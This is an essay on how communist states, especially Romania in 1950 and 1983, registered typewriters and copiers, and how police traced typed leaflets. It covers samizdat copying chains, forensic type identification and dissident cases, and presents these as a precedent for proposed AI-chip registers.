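# Typewriter and copier registration in communist states as a precedent for registering computing hardware

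## Why communist states policed typewriters and copiers

Several communist governments in Europe made people and offices declare their typewriters, photocopiers and duplicators (stencil, spirit or similar machines that make many copies of a page). The rules differed by country, but they were meant to help the police learn who had produced a forbidden text and to keep the machines away from people the police distrusted. Romania's 1983 decree is the best known of these laws.

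Communist states policed typewriters and copiers because people could use them to evade censorship. The state ran the publishing houses, and its censors decided what the houses could print. But the owner of a private typewriter could stack thin sheets with carbon paper between them, type a page once and produce several copies that no editor, printer or censor had seen.

Soviet readers called the texts that they copied and passed on in this way samizdat, or "self-publishing". The word began as a joke. According to Komaromi (2004), in *The Material Existence of Soviet Samizdat*, the poet Nikolai Glazkov reportedly put a mock publisher's name on his manuscripts from 1952 to parody the acronyms of the state publishing houses. The practice became common in the 1960s and spread to other communist countries in the 1970s. People circulated poems, novels, religious writing and reports of arrests,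 even though the police could arrest a person merely for having such a text, especially in the early years.

### How samizdat multiplied

Samizdat makers preferred typewriters because the alternatives were worse. Komaromi explains that the state tightly controlled copying machines and mimeographs. A camera could make any number of copies, but it needed photographic paper and the result was bulky. Copying by hand was slow, and a ballpoint pen pressed through carbon paper made about three legible copies, while a typewriter made up to five, according to *Samizdat* by Gateway to Russia, a state-funded Russian outlet. In a line by the singer Aleksandr Galich, the "Erika", an East German portable, makes four copies, while The Moscow Times' *The Lost Art of Samizdat* (2011) puts the range at five to ten.

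Five copies is a small edition, but the number grew when readers retyped the text. In the simplest version, which Jury describes in *Networking Before the Internet*, an author gives five copies to five trusted people, each of them types five more, and so on. The second round yields 25 copies, the third 125, the fourth 625 and the fifth 3,125. By then 3,905 copies exist, produced in 781 separate typings, each by a different person.

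Real chains grew more slowly because most readers did not retype a novel. Growth depended on the number of copies from each typing, multiplied by the number of readers per copy and the share of readers who typed the text again. If each typing produced five copies and each copy had ten readers, the chain would continue without growing when one reader in 50 retyped the text, and the number of typings would double each round when one in 25 did. The Moscow Times' guess that a book could reach hundreds and perhaps thousands of readers fits a chain in this range.

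Each typist who copied a text could add mistakes to those already in it. The editors of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a Moscow human rights bulletin that ran from 1968 to 1983, asked readers to take care when they retyped an issue for friends. The editors did not print their names and addresses. University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat* recounts that a reader with news gave it to the person who had supplied the copy, and that person passed it back along the chain of suppliers. When the KGB, the Soviet state security service, built a case against the bulletin in 1973, it could find only one incorrect fact in 27 issues.

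This way of publishing was hard to police. There was no printing house to raid, and seizing one copy left the others in circulation. A page from the fourth round of typing bore the marks of the fourth typist's machine, so even a perfect trace led to that copyist rather than the author, and the police then had to question the copyist about where the text came from. Some copyists had no part in writing the text. Komaromi told Alfaro in an interview that authors and editors asked typists, mostly women, to make exact copies, and sometimes paid them.

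### Four kinds of control

A register is an official list that links each machine to an owner and a place. A register alone does little to control a text, but police can use it to find owners, and owners who have given the police their names and addresses may hesitate to type anything risky.

A permit is official permission to own or use a machine, which officials can refuse or withdraw. Permits let the state act before a forbidden text appears, without laboratory analysis. Officials check each applicant and refuse those with a political record.

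To trace a page of unknown origin to a registered typewriter, the police need a type specimen, which is a sheet typed on that machine and kept for comparison with later texts. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, collected samples of typewriting for this purpose.

Many people shared each office photocopier or duplicator, so tracing a leaflet to a machine would still leave a whole staff under suspicion. The machines were therefore kept in locked rooms, where someone logged who made which copies and when. Unlike a type specimen, the log could identify a person, but it was only as reliable as the person who controlled access to the room.

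Governments combined these measures, so their separate effects are hard to judge. In Romania, typewriter owners had to register their machines with the militia, the ordinary police, and samizdat never became as strong there as elsewhere in the bloc. But Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this weakness primarily to the country's political police, which it judges the most repressive in the bloc. Because states that register typewriters also tend to tap telephones and recruit informers, the weakness of Romanian samizdat is poor evidence of what registration achieved.

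### How a typed page leads to a machine

Examiners first identify a typewriter's make and model, then look for the individual machine. Under a standard by SWGDOC (2013), a working group of American document examiners, the examiner works out what kind of mechanism made the page, measures the spacing of letters and lines, and compares the letter shapes with a library of known typefaces. Two common sizes of type, pica and elite, fit ten and twelve letters to the inch respectively, according to *The Questioned Typewritten Document* by the law professor and document examiner Moore (1959). Manufacturers also changed their designs from time to time. Moore writes that an examiner can usually give the make, the model and an approximate date from a clear page of sufficient length alone.

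Examiners identify an individual typewriter by its damage and wear. In an ordinary typewriter of the period, each key drives its own metal arm with a letter at the end. Some arms loosen and some letters chip more than others. One machine may print its *a* slightly above the line, tilt its *e* to the left, and leave off part of the foot of its *r*. Few machines have the same combination of faults, though many have one of them. SWGDOC cautions that some faults are common to a whole make or model and so cannot distinguish one machine from others of the same kind.

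To take a good specimen, the examiner types the entire keyboard several times in capitals and small letters, with heavy, medium and light pressure, and records the serial number, date and place. SWGDOC also recommends typing an *n* or an *h* between the other letters. On a standard keyboard, these two sit near the middle and strike the paper almost squarely, so they shift sideways but hardly up or down, and the examiner can judge the position of neighbouring letters against them.

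Such a comparison identifies the machine but not the typist. Moore quotes an American court's observation that the peculiarities of the type "would be the same whether X or Y pressed the keys". Moore thinks an examiner can sometimes identify the typist too, but only with a large amount of known typing, and more of it if the typist is skilled. This gap matters less to police with a register than it would in a courtroom, because they have the owner's name and can make the owner explain who used the machine.

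Specimens also go out of date, because a typewriter's output changes with use. Moore therefore advises lawyers to find known typing from about the same date as the disputed page, and he cites an authority who preferred such pages to the machine itself. A sheet that an owner handed in ten years ago may lack the defects that would identify the machine today, so police who rely on a file of specimens have to keep collecting them.

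#### How reliable the method was

The best figures come from the United States, in the Forensic Sciences Foundation's *Laboratory Proficiency Testing Program Report No. 20 Questioned Document Examination* (1977). The organisers sent laboratories a threatening letter and its envelope, with samples from three typewriters, and 74 laboratories returned results. The envelope was typed on a Royal upright, an ordinary office machine. Sixty-six laboratories identified the typewriter correctly, seven reached no conclusion and one had received no envelope. The letter was harder to match. It was typed with the metal ball of an IBM Selectric, which a typist can move from one machine to another. Only 39 laboratories matched the letter to the right sample, 26 reached no conclusion and nine wrongly said that none of the three typewriters had produced it.

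No laboratory named a wrong typewriter for either item, which suggests that when careful examiners erred, they tended to miss a match. But they had only three candidates and plenty of clean typing. A police file may hold hundreds of thousands of machines, and a file that large will include a wrong one that looks like a match by chance.

Hilton (1959), in *The Influence of Variation on Typewriting Identification*, gives another reason for caution. Every typewriter varies from one impression to the next, because of loose parts, a pitted roller or an uneven touch. Hilton, an examiner, took letters from a single document and arranged them in two columns that seem to come from different machines. The *e* slants differently in each, the *a* sits at a different height, and only one column shows damage to the *b*. He expected still more variation between pages typed with different numbers of carbon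 copies, and a Soviet officer was likely to be working from a blurred carbon on poor paper.

There were also no good figures for how rare a given set of defects was. Hilton measured no frequencies. Decades later, Manzolillo and Muehlberger (2004), in *An Update on the Study of the Randomness of Smith Corona Typescript*, were still testing whether certain defects arise at random. Their earlier study, presented in 1999, covered only four electronic machines and seven printwheels, the plastic discs that carry the letters. It showed that putting a disc in backwards once can cause many defects. Two defects from the same mishap are much weaker evidence than two that arose separately, and an examiner can't tell from the page which kind it has.

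### A worked example

Suppose that a country has registered 200,000 typewriters and holds a type specimen from each. All the numbers in this example are invented. The police pick up an anonymous leaflet. One registered machine in 50 has the same typeface and spacing, which leaves 4,000. On the leaflet one letter prints too high and another has a broken foot, and each of these defects occurs on one machine in ten. If the defects arise independently, one machine in 100 has both. The whole pattern then occurs on one machine in 5,000:

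200,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 40 machines

A list of forty candidates is too long to justify an arrest but short enough to investigate. The leaflet turned up in a county that has a tenth of the country's typewriters, so if its author lives there, about four candidates remain. The police look up those four owners in their files, find that one of them once signed a petition, and visit that owner first.

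All four machines matched the leaflet equally well, so the police based their final choice on the owners' political records. Even if the petitioner was innocent, the forensic work had given the police a reason to search the house.

This estimate depends heavily on the two defects being independent. If one fall from a desk tends to cause both, then nearly one machine in ten has the pair, and the police face almost 400 candidates instead of 40. At two minutes a sheet, one examiner would need more than three years of full-time work to go through 200,000 specimens, so even a complete collection is close to useless for tracing if it is unsorted. Sorting the file by typeface cuts the job to 4,000 sheets, or a little over three weeks.

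Without specimens on file, the police could not identify a typewriter from the register alone. A register of makes and models could still be used to list the 4,000 owners of the right kind of machine, but it would contain nothing about defects. The police would have to collect a typed sheet from every owner, or wait until an informer or an intercepted letter gave them a name. Examiners could then only test a machine that was already under suspicion, as they usually do in ordinary criminal cases. In the Leopold and Loeb case, which Moore uses as an example, examiners linked a ransom note to a typewriter that belonged to Leopold, one of the two accused. They needed only one comparison and no national file.

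If the leaflet was typed on an unregistered machine, such as one borrowed abroad or inherited and never declared, the search fails and the police can't tell that it has failed. About 40 registered machines still fit the leaflet, because the pattern is that common, but all of those matches are false. Anyone who planned to type forbidden texts had good reason to look for an unregistered machine, so the register was probably least complete for the people the police most wanted to find.

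Lawmakers and researchers now propose registers for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Like the communist registers of typewriters and copiers, these would link each machine to an owner and a place. Both supporters and critics of chip registration have reason to study how police and officials used the communist registers.

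## Romania's registration rules of 1950 and 1983

At least twice, in 1950 and in 1983, Romania's communist government ordered typewriter owners to register their machines. Nicolae Ceaușescu's 1983 decree drew attention abroad, but the earlier order was similar and came fifteen years before he took power.

### The order of 1950

The evidence for the 1950 decree is a one-page CIA report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950). It describes a decree requiring owners to register every typewriter and "reproduction machine" with the militia that July. Large numbers of clandestine leaflets were attacking the government and calling for sabotage, and government and ruling-party officials kept receiving insulting letters. According to the CIA, the authorities hoped to stop both by registering the machines and then confiscating them from people they did not trust.

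The CIA marked the report as unevaluated, so the agency had not yet judged whether it was reliable. An informant could easily have been right that the order existed, because a government has to tell owners to register. The plan to confiscate the machines is less certain, because it had not yet been carried out and a hostile informant may have guessed at it.

The government had created the militia only eighteen months earlier, in January 1949, to replace the police and gendarmerie, which it considered "bourgeois". Of the first 35,000 members, 161 had a university degree and more than a quarter had four years of schooling or less. The CIA did not mention type specimens, and few of these members could have compared typefaces. To confiscate a machine, an officer needed only the owner's name and address and an opinion of the owner's politics.

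It is unclear how far the militia carried out the plan. Romanians still owned typewriters in 1983, so it can't have confiscated them all for good. It is also unclear whether the 1950 order was still in force by then. The *Situation Report* (1983) of 18 April, from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, covered the later decree under the heading "New Restrictions on the Use of Typewriters and Copying Machines", which could describe either a tightening of old rules or a fresh start. But if the militia had kept a complete register with specimens since 1950, the government would have had little reason to make owners bring in their machines in 1983. Either the old register had lapsed or it lacked something that the police now wanted.

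### The date of the 1983 decree

Writers usually cite the later law as Decree 98 of 28 March 1983, and press reports from that spring fit this date. *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983), an article in The Eighth Hungarian Tribe, a Hungarian émigré magazine published in Pennsylvania, puts the announcement in the first week of April. The Orlando Sentinel reported the new ban on 15 April. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* gives 28 April as the date the decree took effect, which would have left owners a month to prepare.

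A later account, *Human rights in Romania* (1989) by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, which decides asylum claims, dates the "typewriter decree" to October 1985. The original law can't be that late, since newspapers had written about it two and a half years earlier. The report drew on a January 1986 article in the magazine Index on Censorship, and its researchers may simply have mistaken the date. The government may also have added to its rules in October 1985. The report's list of duties is the fullest in these accounts, but some of those duties may therefore be newer than the 1983 decree.

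### What owners had to do

The émigré magazine *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe* described a rule for privately owned typewriters, while the sociologist Câmpeanu (1986) wrote in *Birth and Death in Romania* that all typewriters had to be registered. Câmpeanu lived in Romania and smuggled his article out to *The New York Review of Books*, which withheld his name to protect him. The two accounts are compatible if the magazine reported only on private owners. The heading in the broadcaster's bulletin shows that the new restrictions also covered copying machines, which were mostly in offices. The state had other ways to watch office machines, since Câmpeanu wrote that virtually every business had a member of the secret police with a permanent desk on the premises, in addition to informers.

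According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, private owners of typewriters needed authorisation from the militia, which recorded their address and other personal details. Buying or inheriting a typewriter also required authorisation, and lending one or renting it out was illegal. The magazine The Eighth Hungarian Tribe reported that owners also had to take their machines to the local police station, where officers recorded and "fingerprinted" them. The magazine did not explain the word, but it almost certainly means that the officers took a sample of each machine's type.

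A specimen could not identify the typist, so an owner whose machine matched a leaflet could claim that a friend had borrowed it. Once lending was illegal, an owner who said this was admitting to another offence. A relative in the same flat might still have typed the leaflet without the owner's knowledge, but the police could start with one household instead of all the owner's friends.

Under the decree, a typewriter's permit did not pass to the owner's heir. Anyone who inherited or bought a machine had to apply for their own permit, even the child of a trusted official. Typewriters last for decades, and without the inheritance rule, every owner's death would have left an error in the register and put a machine in the hands of someone the militia had not checked.

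Câmpeanu also reported that owners had to take their typewriters to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. The Canadian researchers did not list this duty, but Câmpeanu was living under the rules and wrote three years after they began. His report also supports the view that the police held specimens, because an officer can't tell whether a bent or filed letter is new damage without an earlier typed sheet for comparison.

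An owner who planned to type leaflets could file down a letter after registering the machine, so that the leaflets would no longer match the specimen. A yearly inspection could not prevent this, but the owner would have to explain the change within twelve months or undo it convincingly. The inspection also proved that the owner still had the machine and let the militia replace an outdated specimen.

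None of this would have required many officers. If Romania had 200,000 private typewriters (an invented figure) and each inspection took ten minutes, the inspections would have taken about 33,000 hours a year. Câmpeanu gave the legal working week as 46 hours, so about 15 full-time officers could have done the work, in a country with more than forty districts. Carefully comparing each new sheet with the old one would have taken more time. Most of the burden fell on the owners, who had to carry a heavy machine to the station and back every year.

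### Who could be refused

The émigré magazine quoted the Orlando Sentinel as reporting that Romania was banning citizens who posed a "danger to public order or state security" from possessing or using typewriters. The magazine left words out of the middle of the quoted sentence, so the newspaper may have listed other grounds as well.

Article 166 of Romania's Criminal Code already contained a similar phrase. It set a prison sentence of five to fifteen years for "propaganda against the socialist state" and, as the Canadian researchers noted, also covered any action "from which danger to the security of the State may result". Amnesty International found that the authorities often used the article against people who criticised Ceaușescu personally. The government therefore didn't need a typewriter decree to make hostile leaflets illegal, or to punish the people who wrote them severely.

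But under Article 166, prosecutors had to identify something the accused had done, however loosely the law defined it. Officers reportedly refused permits based on the kind of person the applicant was, so they could turn down someone who had never typed anything hostile because of what that person might type later.

The militia, which was part of the Interior Ministry, issued the authorisations and so formally decided who was dangerous. It would also investigate any leaflet that turned up. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe wrote that the police gave permits to "loyal citizens" and denied them to people they regarded as "enemies of the regime". In one case it described, the officer in charge at the station belonged to the Securitate, the political police. If that detail is right, the Securitate had a direct part in the decisions, at least in some places. None of these accounts mentions a court or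 any right of appeal.

The magazine also claimed that the police confiscated the typewriters of people they refused permission and paid them nothing. A ban on possession implies that owners had to give up their machines, but it doesn't show whether they were paid. The magazine is unreliable on such details. It was campaigning against the Romanian government, which it accused of genocide in the same issue, and it gave no source for its report that an 84-year-old widow had been jailed for three months over her late husband's typewriter, even though she had reported it to the police herself.

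Applying was risky for an owner with a political record. If the militia refused the permit, the owner lost the typewriter, and the militia learned that someone they distrusted had been able to type at home. They could then take a sample of the machine's type and compare it with leaflets they had already collected. An owner who did not apply kept the typewriter but now held it illegally, so the militia could bring a charge if they found it, whatever the owner had typed.

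### Why the government issued the decree

Time wrote that the decree's "stated purpose" was to stop "Rumanian troublemakers" from typing anti-Communist leaflets. The decree is unlikely to have used those words, which come from a humorous essay on the decline of the manual typewriter. The phrase about public order and state security sounds much more like a government's. Radio Romania International, looking back on the period, said the purpose was to stifle samizdat. These explanations differ in wording but largely agree with each other and with what the CIA reported in 1950, when leaflets were also the main complaint.

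Type specimens are useful only for tracing unsigned writing, such as leaflets and anonymous letters, and many Romanian dissidents signed their names. The Canadian researchers called the open letter a common form of protest. In March 1989, for example, six former high officials of the Communist Party sent one to Ceaușescu, and the authorities knew at once whom to interrogate. A refused permit could make such a letter harder to type, but the specimens did not help trace it.

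The Eighth Hungarian Tribe offered a narrower explanation, presenting the decree as part of an offensive against the roughly three million Hungarians of Transylvania. It claimed that this offensive had provoked a strong reaction in the West, but the latest newspaper article it listed dates from 8 March 1983, almost three weeks before the decree. Western papers were already writing about the treatment of Hungarians by then, and one headline from December 1982 concerned the uncertain fate of a Hungarian poet.

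This leaves open whether Hungarian samizdat prompted the decree. The timing would fit, but the magazine's article doesn't mention samizdat, the reported ground for refusal doesn't mention nationality, and the rules applied to the whole country. A broad ground would have let officers treat Hungarian applicants more harshly without the law mentioning them, but such treatment wouldn't show why the government wanted the decree.

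The decree also followed several others that made ordinary behaviour a crime. Câmpeanu cited one from October 1981 that set prison terms of six months to five years for buying more than a month's food for one's family. Another, from December 1981, allowed up to two years in prison for workers who left the factory without permission or brought cigarettes or matches onto the shop floor. In January 1982 the government ordered everyone in the countryside to do farm work, including children from the age of ten.

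Câmpeanu traced the hardship of these years partly to $12 billion of foreign debt, which the government was repaying by cutting what Romanians could consume. The government had reason to expect protest, since more than 30,000 coal miners had gone on strike in the late 1970s. While rationing bread, it may well have worried about who could print leaflets, although Câmpeanu did not make this connection. He mentioned the typewriter rule in a single sentence, directly after one about secret policemen in the workplace.

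Western reports in 1983 treated the decree as new. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe called it unique in the history of mankind, apparently unaware of the order of 1950. Time took it as another sign that the typewriter was becoming obsolete. Yet in October 1989 the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada still listed the decree among the legal limits on free expression in Romania. Ceaușescu fell from power that December, and the militia, which had issued the permits, was dissolved on the 27th.

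## How the Romanian register was enforced and evaded

The best-documented evasion of typewriter registration in Romania took place shortly before the decree of 28 March 1983. Ion Bugan and his wife Mioara, shopkeepers from a village near Galați in the east, typed leaflets against the government on a machine they had hidden from the police. The police arrested Ion on 10 March. Their daughter Carmen, who was twelve at the time, described the case in her memoir *Burying the Typewriter* and obtained the Securitate's files on the family.

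### The Bugans' two typewriters

The Securitate distrusted Ion Bugan long before he typed a leaflet. Carmen Bugan writes in *How the secret police tracked my childhood* that an informer gave away his plan to hijack an airliner in 1961, and that a border patrol caught him 400 metres short of the border in 1965. He left prison for the second time in January 1969, and officers kept following him.

By 1981 the family's shop had little food to sell. The couple bought two typewriters and registered only one with the police. At night they used the other to type flyers about shortages and human rights abuses, which they drove around the country and put in letterboxes. They kept the registered machine for harmless jobs such as shopping lists, according to Gulf News' *Book review* of the memoir. Bailey's (2012) review, also titled *Burying the Typewriter*, identifies the hidden machine as an Erika,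 the East German portable that Galich sang about. Ion Bugan had bought it second-hand.

The police kept coming to the Bugans' house to compare the print of the registered typewriter with the letters officers had collected. The registered typewriter had not produced those letters, so an accurate comparison could not have found a match. Having one registered machine may even have helped the Bugans, since they had something to show when officers came.

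Bailey's account suggests that the police were not satisfied. He writes that Ion Bugan, after learning that the Securitate was trying to track down the Erika, put it in a white plastic box and buried it in the back garden at night. Examiners could have identified the make from the flyers. Gulf News instead reports that the couple buried the machine before dawn, after their night's typing. They may have done both at different times.

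These visits also suggest that Romanians had to register typewriters before the 1983 decree, apparently under the order of 1950 or some rule that replaced it. Carmen Bugan wrote her account about thirty years later and could have misdated a later rule, but her father was in prison from March 1983 until February 1988, so the police must have been checking his typewriter against the letters before the decree. The repeated visits suggest that the police had no usable typing sample from his machine on file, which may be one reason the government wanted owners to bring their typewriters in.

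### What led the police to Ion Bugan

On 10 March 1983 Ion Bugan fixed placards to the roof of his red Dacia, drove through the centre of Bucharest, threw leaflets out of the window and blew a whistle to attract attention. Amnesty International's *Romania Human Rights Violations in the Eighties* (1987) describes a picture of Ceaușescu on the car with the caption "We don't want you, hangman". Because Bugan protested openly from his own car, the police did not need to trace a typewriter to identify him.

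The secret police searched his home after the arrest. The Irish Times' *Bullying, surveillance and exile* recounts that Carmen Bugan came back from school that afternoon to find them in the living room, and that they then tore up the garden. Sweeney writes in *At War with Ceausescu*, a review of the memoir, that senior Securitate men came one day and dug up the typewriter. An interview with Carmen Bugan in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reprinted from the Guardian, also places the discovery after the arrest.

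The quoted parts of the police files fit this order of events. *Archival identity* (Stefanescu, 2024) quotes a file that describes Ion Bugan as "condemned for propaganda against the socialist regime". It also quotes a surveillance order in which the Securitate justified watching him on the grounds that he often changed his home and job and openly said he was not afraid of the Securitate. Neither passage mentions a match between typewriters.

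According to Dawn, the Securitate's files included a short story that Carmen had typed on the forbidden Erika when she was eleven. It would have been a good specimen of the machine's type and could have given him away. But if the police had held it before the arrest, they would have had little reason to keep testing the registered typewriter, so they probably took the story during a search.

The files can't rule out an earlier match. They run to more than 4,500 pages, according to The World's *How one writer retraced her roots through Romania's secret police records* (2014), but Carmen Bugan found that pages were missing and parts of others had been blacked out. In a conference talk published under the title *Carmen Bugan*, she also warned that some of the major events recorded in her life were invented. Still, all the known evidence indicates that the police suspected Ion Bugan because of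 his past, arrested him because he protested in public, and found the typewriter later.

A court gave him ten years under Article 166, the law against propaganda. He served almost five and came home under an amnesty.

### Inspections in practice

Câmpeanu reported in 1986 that owners took their typewriters to the police station once a year, but officers came to the Bugans' house repeatedly. The two accounts probably describe different procedures. The yearly inspection covered every registered owner and kept the register up to date, while a house visit let the police compare a suspect's typewriter with particular letters.

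Later recollections in the press are vaguer. Bailey mentions that the state gave each typewriter an identification number. Gulf News reports that the Bugans presented their machine to the Securitate, and Sweeney also writes that owners had to register their typewriters with the secret police. None of these reviewers says how often inspections took place, so the evidence for yearly inspections comes from Câmpeanu. The reviews are also weak evidence that the Securitate ran the register, because foreign writers often use its name for the Romanian police in general. The militia issued the permits, although the Securitate could presumably consult the militia's records.

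An inspection could not rule out that an owner had another typewriter. The Bugans could have passed inspection with one typewriter every year while typing leaflets at home on another one.

The police could find a hidden typewriter only by searching the house or hearing about the machine from somebody. The seller of a second-hand typewriter might remember the buyer. The noise could also give a typist away. Carmen Bugan told her interviewer that she heard the keys every night. Her family lived in a village house, but in a block of flats a neighbour might have heard them through the wall too. Because unregistered typewriters were illegal, such a neighbour had something definite to report even without having seen a leaflet.

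### Leaflets made by other means

Radu Filipescu, an engineer in his twenties at an electronics plant in Bucharest, printed leaflets at home. Early in 1983 he posted large numbers of them through letterboxes in blocks of flats. The leaflets called on people to gather in Palace Square on 30 December and demand that Ceaușescu be replaced. Police arrested him on 7 May 1983 after catching him putting leaflets into letterboxes, according to a dictionary of political prisoners on the Romanian site Procesul Comunismului. Amnesty International reported that they then searched his home and found the printing equipment and about 2,000 more leaflets.

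Filipescu was arrested nine days after the typewriter decree took effect, if Time had the date right, but there is no sign that the decree played a part. A file of typewriter specimens could not help the police trace leaflets that were printed rather than typed. Filipescu could make copies with his printing equipment, but he still had to carry them into one building after another. If he left 50 leaflets at each block and ran a one per cent risk of arrest each time, delivering the remaining 2,000 would have taken 40 visits and carried a one-in-three chance of arrest.

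A military court tried him in September. The hearing lasted 43 minutes, and he received ten years under the same article as Ion Bugan. The government released him in April 1986 after wide publicity abroad.

The police caught the journalist Petre Mihai Băcanu and his colleagues at an earlier stage. Băcanu and Anton Uncu worked for the daily newspaper România Liberă, Alexandru Chivoiu was a typesetter there, and Mihai Creangă worked for a magazine. *Revolt Against Silence* (1989), a staff report by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US government body that monitors human rights, describes how the police arrested all four in January 1989 and accused them of preparing a manifesto against Ceaușescu to hand out around his birthday on 26 January.

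It is unclear how the police learned of the plan. If the accusation was accurate, the group had not yet distributed anything, so the police can't have traced a leaflet back to a machine. They more likely learned of the manifesto from an informer or through surveillance. The presence of a typesetter suggests that the group meant to print the text, and newspaper type would not have appeared in a register of typewriters.

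The police held the four men for several months and treated them brutally. Băcanu reportedly received six years for illegal trading in cars, coffee and other goods, and the authorities sent the other three into internal exile. The police later arrested three more journalists from the paper for allegedly sympathising with them.

The police sometimes tried to trace a text by comparing large numbers of samples. In 1981 someone was writing anti-communist slogans on walls and fences in the northern town of Botoșani. Radio Romania International reports that experts analysed more than 47,000 handwriting samples and decided that the author was a scholar or a misfit. At two minutes a sample, one examiner working the legal 46-hour week would have needed about 34 weeks to check them all.

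On the night of 18 October a patrol saw a young man writing on a wall in chalk. He was a schoolboy, the subject of the article *Mugur Călinescu (1965-1985)*. The police had been prepared to collect samples on this scale, but they still needed officers on the street to catch him. Chalk letters are harder to compare than typed ones, so a search through type specimens might still have worked.

### The claim about Ilona Bartha

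The magazine The Eighth Hungarian Tribe named Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow, as the first known victim in Cluj of the 1983 decree. According to the magazine, her late husband, a former freelance journalist, had left an old typewriter in the attic of a house she now shared with five other families. When she reported it at the police station, the officer told her to bring it in. She answered that it was too heavy and that the police could fetch it and keep it. A week later they took the typewriter and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine. She received three months in jail.

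The magazine published the story in August 1983, so all of this could have happened after the decree. Under the rule that an heir needed a new permit, she would also have been breaking the law. But the magazine gave no source, so the story is best treated as the magazine's claim.

If this account is true, the police jailed a woman who had told them about her typewriter and offered to give it away. Other people with old typewriters would have learned to keep quiet about them, and the register would have become less complete. The government therefore had a practical reason to be lenient with people who came forward, whatever it thought of their politics.

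### What is known about the register's results

Without figures, nobody can measure how well the register worked. Câmpeanu, Carmen Bugan and Radio Romania International do not say how many typewriters Romanians registered, how many permits the militia refused, how many machines it seized or how many authors the police traced through type specimens. Police archives may contain such counts, since officers who compared 47,000 handwriting samples evidently kept records.

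Individual cases are a poor substitute, but they show how the police caught people. Besides Bugan and Filipescu, Amnesty International lists Gheorghe Năstăsescu, a building worker who was sentenced to nine years after he made a speech and handed out leaflets from scaffolding in a Bucharest street. Dumitru Iuga, an electrician, organised a group of students and young workers in the summer of 1983, and the police arrested them before they could carry out their plans. There is no sign in any of these cases that a type specimen led to the arrest.

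Type specimens may have played a part in other cases. In November 1982 the police arrested Ernő Borbély, László Búzás and Katalin Bíró, three Hungarians from Transylvania, in connection with the samizdat journal *Ellenpontok* ("Counterpoints"). Borbély recalled in an interview with Radio Romania International that the Securitate tapped them everywhere and had many collaborators. Surveillance is therefore the likelier explanation for the arrests, but the police could also have compared typewriters.

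The known cases are also a biased sample. A man who drives through the capital with placards on his car has many witnesses, and foreign radio stations may take up his case. A clerk whom the police traced through an anonymous letter might have lost her job without a trial, and no human rights organisation would have heard of her. The lack of known successes is therefore weak evidence that specimens never worked.

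A count of convictions for owning an unregistered typewriter would not settle the matter either. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe found that the authorities often charged dissidents with offences such as trafficking in coffee. The poet Dan Deșliu faced that charge after he gave an interview to the Voice of America in 1989. Police who found an unregistered typewriter in a dissident's home could have charged the owner over coffee instead, and the count would miss that case. They could also have used the typewriter as a pretext against somebody they had already decided to punish, and the count would wrongly attribute that conviction to the register.

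### Why Romania had so little samizdat

Romania had less samizdat than the Soviet Union, Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Poland. A register of machines can't explain this by itself, since Poland also registered printing equipment and had a far larger underground press. Borbély attributed the difference to people in Hungary having more freedom, although the authorities watched dissidents there too. His group obtained many of its texts from Hungary, Austria and France.

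The timing suggests that the 1983 decree was not the main cause of samizdat's scarcity. Samizdat was already scarce when Borbély's group started its work, and the police broke up the group four months before the decree. This is not a clean test of registration's effect, because the older registration rule was probably in force all along. If it was, the Bugans still evaded it for about two years with a second-hand typewriter.

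The state had also broken up the groups that might have built an underground press. In 1977 the writer Paul Goma wrote an open letter about human rights, and more than 200 people signed it. The police arrested him, interrogated signatories and had some of them sent to psychiatric hospitals. Goma left the country that November. In 1979 a group in Bucharest and another city announced a free trade union, and a foreign radio station broadcast its declaration. Within a week the police had arrested its two representatives. Their sentences on appeal were five and a half and three and a half years.

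Foreign radio may also have made samizdat less necessary. Borbély hoped to get his group's texts to Radio Free Europe, Deutsche Welle and the Voice of America, which could broadcast them back to Romania. A letter read out on the radio reached far more people than five carbon copies, so a Romanian with one typewriter and few trusted friends had good reason to send a text abroad rather than copy it at home. Radio can't be the whole explanation, though, because countries with a large underground press had the same stations.

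Events in 1989 suggest that fear mattered more than access to typewriters, at least for signed protests. The typewriter rules had not changed, yet several well-known writers sent open letters to Ceaușescu or criticised him in the foreign press that spring. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe attributed these protests to anger over his plan to demolish thousands of villages, rumours of a leadership crisis and an upcoming meeting of the United Nations Human Rights Commission. It also thought that the first letters had encouraged others.

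The register may still have deterred people who never tried to type a leaflet and so left no trace in any archive. If it did, the penalty for having an unregistered typewriter was probably not the reason, because Article 166 already carried five to fifteen years in prison. Suppose someone planning a leaflet saw a one-in-five chance of a ten-year sentence, which is an expected sentence of two years. If the register raised that chance to one in four, it added six months to the expected sentence. The three-month sentence that The Eighth Hungarian Tribe reported for the typewriter itself would have added less than one month.

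Deterrence therefore depended mostly on whether people believed that the police could trace their typing, and the police could encourage that belief without tracing anyone. Ion Bugan took the risk seriously enough to buy a second typewriter and bury it. He had already been to prison twice and was willing to go back. Someone with one registered typewriter, a job to lose and nowhere to hide a second machine had much more reason not to type leaflets.

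## Soviet controls on typewriters and photocopiers

In the Soviet Union, a private buyer could take a typewriter home from a Moscow department store, but an institution needed official permission to have a photocopier and was expected to restrict access to it. The evidence supports the claim that the security service collected type specimens from offices and shops. It does not support the broader claim, common in popular accounts, that every Soviet typewriter was on a police register, as typewriters were in Romania.

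### Which typewriters the KGB could trace

The typewriter collector Wright (2019) gives a typical version of the popular claim in *1962 Moskva 6 Serial # 89894*. As he understands it, owners registered all typewriters with the local police, and nobody could type anything without the authorities' approval, but he cites no source. The second part can't be literally true, because officials could not have approved every page people typed at home.

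The historian and editor Sergo Mikoyan, son of the leading Soviet statesman Anastas Mikoyan, recalls in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that offices and stores had to give the local KGB a sheet showing the type printed by every typewriter they had. He writes that the KGB could use these sheets to work out where any typed text came from. He does not mention any requirement for private owners to register their typewriters.

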